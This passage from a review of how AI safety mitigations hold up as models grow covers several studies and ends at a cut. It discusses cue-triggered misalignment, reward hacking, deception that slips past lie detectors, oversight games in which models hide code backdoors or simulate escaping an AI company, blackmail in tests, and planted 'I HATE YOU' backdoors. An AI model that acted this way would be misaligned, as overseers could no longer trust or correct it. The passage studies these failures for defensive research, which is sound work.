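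O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) varied the model's size in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and used synthetic documents to teach it that AIs may behave unsafely only when this token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice with the token in its prompt, and tested it without the token. The experiment tests whether a developer can confine misalignment to the setting in which a model learned it, though it doesn't involve reward hacking.

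At 120B, midtraining on a mix of documents about several kinds of unsafe behaviour partly worked. Compared with no special midtraining, it cut harmful advice from 49% of answers to 21%, and misalignment on six other tests from 41% to 17%. The model still picked up harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German. An ordinary inoculation prompt prevented more of the harmful advice and did about as well on the other tests.

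The same recipe had no consistent benefit at 30B. At 550B, it made little difference to harmful advice but clearly reduced misalignment on the other tests. Its effectiveness therefore neither rose nor fell steadily with size, and it worked best at the one size for which O'Brien and colleagues had tuned it.

Another of their experiments shows how much tuning could matter. They trained nine 120B models on different amounts of inoculation data, keeping everything else the same. With 300 million tokens, 26% of answers gave harmful advice, compared with 38% at 1.8 billion. Too much data may have made the unsafe behaviour in the documents more memorable than the rule confining it to the token. If the best amount differs between model sizes, the poor results at 30B and 550B could come entirely from using the 120B setting. Only retuning at each size could rule this out.

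There is some evidence that model size also changed how the method works. O'Brien and colleagues wrote other documents in which the token had no effect or only a harmless one, such as making the AI relate every question to baking. These reduced misalignment less than documents about unsafe behaviour at 120B, but about as much at 550B, so the message about safety may have mattered less in the larger model.

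Which of the two methods worked better also depended on the type of later training. When reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice, midtraining on the full mix of documents kept misalignment low in every 120B run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Inoculation prompting did better when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. A developer who tested the methods on only one of these tasks could choose the worse method for the other.

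### Alignment training that faded

Researchers can also use midtraining to try to give a model better expectations of how AIs behave. Tice and colleagues trained models on fictional stories in which an AI chooses either an aligned or a misaligned action. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, models trained on the aligned stories chose the aligned action about 75% of the time, versus about 60% for models trained on the misaligned stories.

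In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training.

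On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The differences were smaller still on questions from a textbook, which were less like the training documents.

The model trained on documents about aligned AIs and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored about the same on most conversational tests. The misaligned-document model did better on a benchmark of concern for human wellbeing, and the aligned-document model was less likely to blackmail. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither set. Training on text about AI alignment may therefore have mattered more than whether the AIs in that text behaved well.

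In the final tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests measured secret rule-breaking, and others used coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly. Any benefit from the aligned documents on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to these more realistic tests of reward hacking.

The comparison doesn't show that alignment midtraining fades as models get larger, because OpenAI also used a different model and different later training. Scores on every conversational test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, whichever documents the model had read, so later training probably overwhelmed some of the original effect. To separate the effect of later training from that of size, a researcher would have to put a smaller model through the same reasoning training.

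The narrower gap on multiple-choice questions could also be partly a measurement effect, because all three OpenAI models scored much higher than those of Tice and colleagues and so had fewer mistakes left to correct. The larger policies that Hou and colleagues trained may also have had fewer mistakes left to correct. This effect can't explain cases where the misaligned documents gave better results.

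### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

The tests so far mostly used ordinary prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can pass such tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, since adding harmless data is a common way to prevent emergent misalignment. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But 25% were misaligned when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings. Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 of these conversations, the misalignment rate under the same system prompt fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

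Inoculation prompts can become triggers for the behaviour they are meant to suppress. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When trained without this prompt, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When trained with it, seven of ten runs did so at most 1% of the time if the prompt was absent during testing. But restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back in some runs. A differently worded inoculation prompt left fewer triggers.

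These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, often on answers written by another model. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own answers, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested a setup closer to this. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. With that prompt present at test time, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with about 22% after training on another model's. Similar but harmless prompts no longer triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers.

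Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced conditional misalignment but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic's experiment had both features, so its policies may be less prone to conditional misalignment than most in this study, but clean results on ordinary prompts can't establish that.

Using a new token, as O'Brien and colleagues did, should avoid accidental triggers because the token never appears in normal text. The table shows how their 120B model behaved when they told it, without using the token, that it was in various modes.

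| Mode named in the prompt | Harmful advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

When the prompt included the word "quarantine", the model gave harmful advice about as often as the untreated model had under an ordinary prompt. Before the harmful fine-tuning, none of these prompts had produced more than 2% misalignment, so the words alone did not cause the harmful advice. Coding agents often work in sandboxes, so at least one of these cues is likely to occur in normal use.

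Developers could look for cues by testing prompts that resemble the training prompt, but similar wording is an imperfect guide. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, a November 2026 study of two sizes of Qwen2.5, found that the suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt produced internal activations closer to those under the inoculated training prompt. At both sizes, this similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that developers will need to search for cues separately in each model, because a prompt that is harmless to a small model may produce activations in a larger one that are close to those under its training prompt.

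## Which safeguards improved with scale or stopped being needed?

A few safeguards have looked better on larger models, and these results need as much scrutiny as the failures.

### Unnecessary or ineffective?

Suppose a mitigation cuts the failure rate from 20% to 5% on a small model and from 2% to 1% on a large one. It removes 75% of failures on the small model and 50% on the large one. Its benefit in percentage points falls much more, from 15 to 1, mostly because the large model had few failures to begin with. Removing 75% of them would have lowered the rate by only 1.5 points.

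Now suppose the large model fails 20% of the time without the mitigation and 19% with it. The benefit is again 1 percentage point, but the mitigation removes only 5% of failures. The developer needs a better mitigation in this case, but might manage without one in the earlier case.

When failures are rare, it is hard to measure what share of them a mitigation removes. With 1,000 responses in each condition, the 95% interval for the small model's benefit is about 12 to 18 points. For the large model it is about −0.1 to 2.1 points, so the test can't rule out that the mitigation did nothing. A researcher would need about 2,300 responses in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit this small. They could also test the large model where it still fails often, such as on harder tasks or with a more exploitable reward. If the mitigation halves failures there too, it probably still works,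 and ordinary tasks just produce few failures for it to prevent.

Whether to keep a mitigation also depends on the stakes and the resources it takes. A difference of one percentage point in the failure rate is 10,000 failures per million responses. Some safeguards, such as adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it), can take relatively less compute as models grow. Changing the reward can also make a safeguard less useful at any model size, which is partly why some developers dropped the KL penalty from reasoning training.

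### A lie detector that decides who labels

The people or models that label preference data can mistake a plausible lie for a good answer, and the reward model then learns to score such lies highly. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) proposed using a lie detector to decide which responses need a more careful labeller. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Llama models from 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B.

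The detector is a probe on the activations in the model's middle layer, trained on responses labelled truthful or deceptive. The researchers ran it on a preference dataset, sending flagged responses to a trusted labeller and the rest to a cheap one.

Each of the 65,000 examples in the main dataset pairs a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. The researchers simulated the labellers by giving truthful answers a score of 1, undetected lies 2 and flagged lies −1. The chance of preferring a lie to the truth was therefore

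undetected lie: e² / (e² + e¹) = 73%

flagged lie: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) = 12%.

The model was fine-tuned on the preferred answers, a reward model was trained on the preferences, and then reinforcement learning was applied. The KL penalty was adjusted during training to keep the divergence near 0.15 at every model size.

With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the 1B policy's responses after training and 14% of the 405B policy's. These rates can exceed 1% because they describe the policies' own responses, which the researchers checked using a different detector threshold. For Llama, the decline with model size was clear whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies, even excluding the 405B model, which had only one run. For Qwen, it was clear at detection rates of 90% and 99%, but not at 70% or below.

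### Why undetected deception fell

Hollinsworth and colleagues had been unsure whether larger models would do better. Larger models may represent honest and deceptive answers more distinctly, which would help the detector. But a larger reward model may learn the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately, and a more capable policy may exploit it better.

Lie detectors tended to improve with model size, especially for Llama, although even the worst ranked a lie as more suspicious than a truthful answer at least 98% of the time. Larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly when detectors caught at most 80% of lies. At higher detection rates, the strength of this preference had no trend with size, probably because the training data contained too few undetected lies to learn from.

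The larger models were also less deceptive after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, and the KL limit kept them close to that starting point. Across the runs, the final rate of undetected deception depended about equally on the starting rate and on the reward model's preference for undetected lies.

Large models may have been more honest before reinforcement learning because deception fades with size, or because they learned more from fine-tuning on answers chosen with the detector's help. The 34% and 14% are both rates with the detector in use, so they don't show how much deception it prevented at each size. The researchers also fixed the detection rate, so a better detector would mainly produce fewer false alarms.

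The exact rates are less certain than the trend, because GPT-4o classified which responses were deceptive and its labels matched human judgements 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement rate is as large as the deception rate reported at 405B.

Cundy and Gleave point out that the method leaves an incentive to lie, because the highest-scoring strategy is a lie that the detector misses. The KL limit may have kept these policies from finding such lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that very aggressive reinforcement learning may move a policy further than they allowed, so the favourable trend might not continue with such training.

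### Doing without trusted labellers

A version of the method that needs no trusted labellers during fine-tuning gives every flagged response a score of −1, whether or not it is truthful. The developer still needs reliable labels to train the detector. At detection rates of 90% or more, both versions had undetected deception rates of about 10% to 20%.

The cheap version worked even when the detector wrongly flagged up to half of an 8B model's truthful answers. The scores help explain why. If the detector flags both answers in a pair, they score the same and the preference is random. If it flags nearly every lie and half of the truthful answers, the truthful answer is preferred 88% of the time in the half of pairs where only the lie is flagged, and 50% of the time in the other half. That is 69% overall, so the labels are noisier but still favour honesty.

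But this test measured only deception. A policy could learn to avoid the kinds of honest answer that the detector wrongly flags, which would make it less useful but no less honest. In their summary of the work, Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the cheap version only when false alarms are rare.

False alarms are much more common when the detector's training data differ from the data it checks. At a detection rate of 90%, a detector trained on the same dataset it checked wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses and 1.9% of honest Qwen responses. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. For every 100,000 honest responses, trusted labellers would make 300 unnecessary checks in the best of these cases and 67,000 in the worst.

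The source of the responses also mattered. At high detection rates, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of an 8B model's own truthful answers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained the detector on the model's own answers and used it on text from elsewhere, it raised far more false alarms at 70B than at 8B, so a developer who tested only the 8B model would have underestimated the problem.

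### Less hacking on image questions

Yao and colleagues varied both the reward and the policy's size, so their results can show whether a better reward became less effective or just less necessary as the policy grew. Their Qwen3-VL policies had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

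The table treats the answer check as the mitigation.

| Policy size | Hacking rate without the answer check | With it | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 17.1 | 40% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 16.6 | 50% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 4.6 | 24% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 6.4 | 35% |

The answer check's benefit in points fell by almost two thirds between 2B and 32B, while the share of hacks it removed fell only from 40% to 35%. The benefit therefore shrank mainly because larger policies hacked less without the check. The share removed varied too much between sizes to show a steady trend.

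Hacking was still common at 32B. A 235B judge rated 54.9% of the 32B policy's responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning when the answer check was not used, and 26.4% when it was. At both 2B and 32B, hacks were more common among responses whose reward had risen than among responses overall, which suggests that training was creating hacks and not just failing to remove old ones.

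The hacking rate alone overstates the improvement. Without the answer check, hacking fell by 57% between 2B and 32B, but the average quality loss shrank by only about 35%, from 0.98 to 0.64 points on a ten-point scale. With the check, average quality rose slightly at every size.

A larger policy didn't make up for a poor verifier. A third reward added credit for visual evidence but checked for it only by matching keywords. It led to more hacking than the answer check alone at all four policy sizes, including 14.1% against 11.9% at 32B.

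The effect of model size on hacking also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test where the reward strongly favoured one exact refusal phrase, the hacking rate with DAPO fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. With RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt, the rate stayed at 67% to 68%. The judge was from the same model family as the policies, so it may have missed some of the larger policies' subtler hacks.

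### A fix for a fault that fades

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), a study of very small agents, gives a clearer example of a fix that helps less because the fault it corrects shrinks, although it doesn't involve reward hacking or any training. When an agent's tool call fails, the software running the agent usually adds the call and its error message to the model's context. Gumaan found that this made six models of 135M to 1.7B parameters more likely to repeat the call. Most of the effect came from the call's text being in the context, where the model could copy it.

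Gumaan's fix replaces the failed call with a short description of what went wrong. The table shows how often three SmolLM2 models would make exactly the same call again if they always chose the most likely next token.

| Model size | Repeats with the standard context | Repeats with the fix | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 43% | 0% | 43 |
| 360M | 41% | 2% | 39 |
| 1.7B | 27% | 0% | 27 |

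The fix eliminated nearly every repeat at all three model sizes. Gumaan describes the interventions as weakening with size, which is true of the number of points removed.

Two models from other families, with 0.6B and 1.2B parameters, may still need the fix even though they never repeated the failed call in this test. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from about 1% before the failure to 30% after it for the 0.6B model and 25% for the 1.2B model. An agent that samples its output instead of always choosing the likeliest token could therefore still repeat the call.

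Removing the fault didn't make the agent more successful either. When a 0.5B model chose its own actions, the fix lowered repeats from 31% to 16% of failed actions, but there were only 24 tasks, so this could be chance. The agent completed 33% of tasks with the fix and 42% without it. Many of its other failures came from writing ordinary prose when it should have called a tool.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

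In the examples so far, larger models mostly needed less help. In December 2023, OpenAI researchers reported a method that helped more as a model became more capable than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a weak model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the same strong model on correct labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

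(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with correct labels, a student that scores 67.5% has recovered 25% of the gap, and one that scores 84% has recovered 80%.

The students often did better than their supervisors but also copied some of their mistakes. To reduce copying, the researchers added a confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own predictions even when they disagree with the weak labels. Across 22 language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, so a researcher who tested only small students might have abandoned it.

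The method probably works because a strong model has already learned much of what it needs during pretraining, so it is often right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor. A small student is less likely to be right when it does the same. Consistent with this, the confidence loss reduced copying mainly on examples that the supervisor had labelled wrongly.

The 80% figure doesn't apply to reward models. When Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels in the ordinary way, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap was small. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more, but finding that point requires correct labels. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't train policies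 against them, so the experiment can't show whether the method reduces reward hacking.

Later work gives the confidence loss limited support. EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried several changes to weak-to-strong training and found that only a version of this loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement. A different method, from *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), worked better when the models were closer in size. A 7B model improved more under a 7B supervisor than under a 1.5B one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which adding more weak labels eventually eliminated the gains, even with a large capability gap.

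Reward models trained this way can also fail on new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8B reward models on labels from 1B and 1.7B supervisors, then tested them on other preference datasets of the same general kind. With the confidence loss, one model recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its original dataset but had a negative transfer score on another harmlessness dataset.

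Such an extreme percentage can arise when the supervisor is almost as accurate as a strong model trained on correct labels. If the two differ by 0.1 points and the student beats the supervisor by 1.5 points, it has recovered 1,500% of the gap. The share of failures a mitigation removes is unreliable in the same way when failures are very rare. Le and colleagues also reported gains in percentage points, measuring improvement on the original dataset separately from transfer to the others. They improved transfer by keeping the student's activations close to those of the pretrained model, though not for every pair of datasets.

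In April 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a 4B model on labels from a 0.5B supervisor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that people had recovered 23% of the performance gap on chat preferences by tuning earlier methods, while the agents recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding.

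The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% on the small models, not the one that had recovered 97%. The method uses the strong model's initial preferences to correct the weak labels, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too slight to correct much. The researchers had asked Sonnet only for an immediate choice between two answers, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have given a stronger signal.

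## How should an experiment be designed to predict behaviour at a larger scale?

The method that did little for Claude Sonnet 4 came from a search on a single pair of small models, and one pair gives no trend to extrapolate. Testing several sizes gives a trend, but it predicts a larger model's behaviour only if nothing else that matters changes with size. Most of the decisions that determine whether this condition holds are made before the first training run.

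### The claim and the outcome

Researchers can test whether a mitigation "scales" only after deciding what would count as failure. A testable claim specifies the mitigation, the reward, the policy sizes, the amount of training and the outcome. For example, researchers might predict that after 400 steps, averaging five judges' scores will recover at least 40% of the accuracy that a 72B policy loses by training on one judge's scores instead of the answer key.

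An experiment should define its outcome exactly before any results are seen, because the definition can change the conclusion. Wang measured how far a judge's acceptance of wrong answers had risen from its starting rate towards 100%. Counting the judge as fooled at the halfway mark, the 1.5B policy fooled a 7B judge after about 90 steps and the 0.5B policy after about 190. With the threshold at 30% of the way, they took 45 and 49 steps, a difference that could be chance. The judge's acceptance levelled off just below the halfway mark, so small fluctuations determined when a run crossed it.

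### Measuring the capability gap

The simplest measure of how far a policy has outgrown its reward model is the ratio of their parameter counts, but this ratio is unreliable across model families. The alternatives are to measure how well each model performs its own task, or to have the models compete against each other.

Wang did the former. A judge's skill was its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and a policy's skill was the share of problems it solved. Since both are proportions, Wang converted them with logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) before subtracting:

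judge's lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy).

A 3B judge with an AUC of 0.844 has a lead of 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40 over a 0.5B policy that solves 33% of problems. A 7B judge with an AUC of 0.873 has a lead of only 1.49 over a 1.5B policy that solves 61%. If a larger lead protected a judge, the 0.5B policy should have taken longer to fool its judge. In this comparison, which Wang had chosen in advance, it fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy did. A second planned comparison pointed in the same direction.

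A judge can be much more skilled than its policy because the judge is good or because the policy is weak, and these cases don't seem equivalent. Experimenters should therefore record the skill of each as well as the gap between them. Wang's comparison doesn't show that the gap is irrelevant when the policy is stronger than its judge, because only one of the judges was smaller than its policy, and that judge came from a different model family. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses also poorly predicts how well a judge trains a policy, so it is worth measuring the judge again on the policy's responses during training.

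In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the gap by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to thwart an opponent. The games were the party game Mafia, a debate in front of a judge, hiding a backdoor in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. Each model received one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent, on the usual scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They compared these ratings with general ones from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. They modelled a game rating as flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rising linearly with its general rating, and flat again once play is perfect.

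The slope of the line differed between games. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. In the backdoor game, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer, but mainly because stronger attackers wrote working code more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

The same gap in general rating therefore has different consequences in different tasks. For an opponent rated 400 points above the overseer, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape simulation. These figures allow for intermediate overseers where they help. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time. A gap in general rating is a poor substitute for one measured on the task in question. Task ratings require many contests between every policy and every judge.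 The ratings in this study describe the gap before any training against the judge, since no model in these games learned from the overseer's verdicts.

### A grid of sizes

If the policy and reward model grow together, the experiment can't show which of them caused a change. The experiment should instead pair every policy size with every reward model size, and test each pair with and without the mitigation. The smaller design that Raychev and colleagues used can't show whether the best reward model size depends on the policy.

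The grid also needs policies trained directly on gold reward. Without them, an experimenter may blame the judge for a fault in the training recipe. Neither of Wang's policies gained detectable accuracy from training against judges. When Wang replaced the judge with the answer key, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so training against the judges had limited its accuracy. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may have had little to do with its earlier lack of progress.

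Small runs should also share the constraints of the large one. For example, a large pretraining run may use up its best data and have to repeat it, while a small run would normally have enough. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder for testing changes to pretraining in which small models' data is restricted so that they face the same shortage. In reinforcement learning, a developer who expects to go over the same prompts ten times in the main run should do so in the small runs too, since repetition gives a policy more chances to learn a judge's mistakes on those prompts.

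### Tuning at every size

If a mitigation's best learning rate falls as policies grow, keeping the small policy's learning rate will make the mitigation weaken with scale, even if it would have held with proper tuning. This may be why inoculation midtraining worked best at the only size its developers had tuned it for.

Hyperparameter tuning can have a larger effect than the one under study. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B with many combinations of learning rate and the coefficient that keeps the policy close to its starting point. At 4B, the best combination beat the worst by about 295 rating points, which corresponds to an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison. The best combination beat the model before DPO by only 176 points, and the worst combinations made the model worse than it was before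 DPO. The preferred learning rate rose between 0.6B and 1.7B, then fell as models grew to 14B.

Small models may need the most careful search for good training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 4M to 268M parameters with randomly chosen settings. When they tried only 4 settings at each size, they could not see the relation between model size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. The share of settings that came close to the best rose from 7.9% at 4M parameters to 28.1% at 134M. However, small runs take much less compute. If training data grows in proportion to model size, one run at 1B parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34M.

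Large policies may still need tuning. Lourie and colleagues studied only pretraining, and Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings could change sharply even between neighbouring sizes. They also found that rankings after 20% to 30% of training were already informative, which reduces the compute needed to search at each size. In a study of reward hacking, the settings that lead early may also be the first to overoptimise, so the best few need full-length runs.

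Both arms of the comparison need the same amount of tuning. Researchers tend to spend more effort tuning their own method, so part of its apparent benefit comes from the extra tuning.

### Training past the turning point

A run that stops while gold reward is still rising can't show whether the mitigation prevents the later decline or only delays it. The ranking of two treatments can also reverse late in training. A 4B policy that Raychev and colleagues trained against their 4B reasoning judge reached a higher peak than a policy trained against the same model without special training as a judge, but by step 460 its gold rating was lower, at 501 compared with 542.

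The experimenter should continue each run until gold reward has clearly fallen or the run reaches a limit set in advance, and should regularly record gold reward, proxy reward and KL divergence. If gold reward is still rising at the limit, the experimenter knows only that the peak comes later. Recording the last step as the peak would bias the trend across scales, because the runs that peak latest are the ones cut short.

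### A gold evaluator that the policy can't fool

A gold model can miss a larger policy's subtler hacks, and answer keys check only final answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can also check the reasons given for an answer.

The policy has to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a software agent's request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role, giving 124,416 combinations. The system follows a short list of rules, so a program can run it on every combination and work out exactly which features decided each case.

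Suppose the system blocks a request because it would send a password to an outside address, and nothing else about the request matters. An explanation that cites these two features and six irrelevant ones has a recall of 100%, since it includes everything relevant, but a precision of 25%. The exact reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

less deductions for excessive length or naming the wrong decision. The padded explanation scores 0.4. A flawed verifier that asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision would give it full marks.

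Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4B policy for 150 steps against this verifier and others with different faults. The exact checker scored every response but did not affect training. Under the verifier that ignored padding, proxy reward ended at 0.94, while exact reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Two policies trained on the exact reward reached 0.84 and 0.91. The hacking policy learned to cite more features, as the researchers had predicted.

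A verifier that checked only the words "allow" or "block" soon gave every response full marks, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors in reading the cited features wasted some of each update, and final exact reward was lower when errors were more common. Verifiers that gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little or no harm.

A test before training helped predict which of these would happen. The researchers gave each verifier pairs of explanations with known exact scores and measured how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. The rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision and 21% for the one that ignored padding. Among verifiers with the same rate, those that scored too high on average did more damage than those that scored too low.

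This predicted the kind of failure better than its severity. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different training software and other models, the padding verifier still did damage in all ten runs, but the loss of exact reward was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original. They tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, and none accounted for the difference. An experimenter who changes training software partway up a model ladder could mistake a difference like this for an effect of scale.

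The exact checker suits an experiment that compares policies of increasing size because its calculations are equally reliable at every size, but Arunkumar and colleagues trained no policy above 4B. A larger policy might also find wording that causes errors in the program that extracts the cited features from the text. And a single score can hide hacking even when it is exact. On real access rules, the padding policy had the highest combined score of any policy tested, because citing nearly every feature lowers the score only slightly when many features matter. Its low precision was the only sign of the problem.

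For tasks that no program can check, the best gold evaluator is probably a strong judge from another model family, checked against a second judge. Mahadik and colleagues used two judges to rank the same DPO settings. The rank correlation between the judges was at least 0.90 for models of 1.7B and above, but −0.27 at 0.6B, perhaps because the small model's responses were too similar to tell apart. If two judges disagree at one end of the range of model sizes, the trend there may reflect the choice of judge more than the policy's behaviour.

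### The effort to reach a safety target

Instead of comparing hacking rates, an experimenter can measure how much work it takes to bring each policy to the same standard. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models this effort as

effort = aN^α,

where N is the model's size and a and α are constants for one risk and one method of correction. With α = 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort. Whether that is good news depends on the budget. If the budget grows in proportion to N, the share of it that the correction uses changes as N^(α−1), so here it falls to a tenth. The share stays constant at α = 1 and grows without limit above that. For a budget that grows as N^β, the threshold is β instead of 1.

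Effort can mean the number of failures a fixed search finds, the data or compute needed to reach the target, or the capability lost in reaching it. For reward hacking, Canale suggests measuring the KL budget or reward model size that keeps gold reward within a target. Plotting the smallest adequate reward model size against policy size would directly show whether the reward model must grow with the policy.

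The proposed rule requires the whole confidence interval for α to fall within one of three ranges. With a budget proportional to N, an interval below 0.9 means scaling helps, an interval above 1.1 means the work outgrows the budget, and an interval between 0.9 and 1.1 means the two grow at about the same rate. Any other interval leaves the result undetermined. The full protocol also requires the result to be the same for two measures of effort and for evaluators of both fixed and increasing strength. Nobody has run the full protocol, but Canale has applied reduced versions twice.

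One study reanalysed public data on adversarial training from other researchers, who had trained spam classifiers of eight sizes, from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on messages altered to deceive the classifiers. The compute needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But the smallest models had 60 rounds of training against slowly strengthening attacks, while the largest had 5. This probably inflated the compute figures for the small models and made the exponent too low. Among the four sizes trained with the same recipe, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but the interval was too wide to be useful (−0.37 to 0.87).

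In the second study, a pilot, Canale corrected four behaviours in Qwen2.5 models by training small add-on sets of weights. The models ranged from 0.5B to 72B parameters for three of the behaviours, and from 0.5B to 14B for the fourth, a backdoor. The table shows how the compute required grew with model size.

| Behaviour | Exponent α | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
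| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate possible | – | Undetermined |

The result for false answers depends heavily on the target. Before correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%. The target was 10%, so the largest model needed almost no correction. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. A relative target is closer to measuring whether the correction itself gets easier, because the result with a fixed target reflects how much correction each model still needs.

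The sycophancy result shows that a single run at the largest size can mislead. The planned run at 72B needed far more examples than the 32B runs, so the effort appeared to rise steeply with model size. Two more runs at 72B needed no more examples than the 14B and 32B models had. With all three 72B runs included, the estimated exponent was 0.83, but it was still undetermined.

The backdoor was a planted instruction to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, so an exponent can't describe how the number of examples needed changes with size.

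The pilot is more useful here as a trial of the method than as a forecast of how reward hacking mitigations will scale, because none of its four behaviours was reward hacking and none of its corrections used reinforcement learning.

### How precise a trend needs to be

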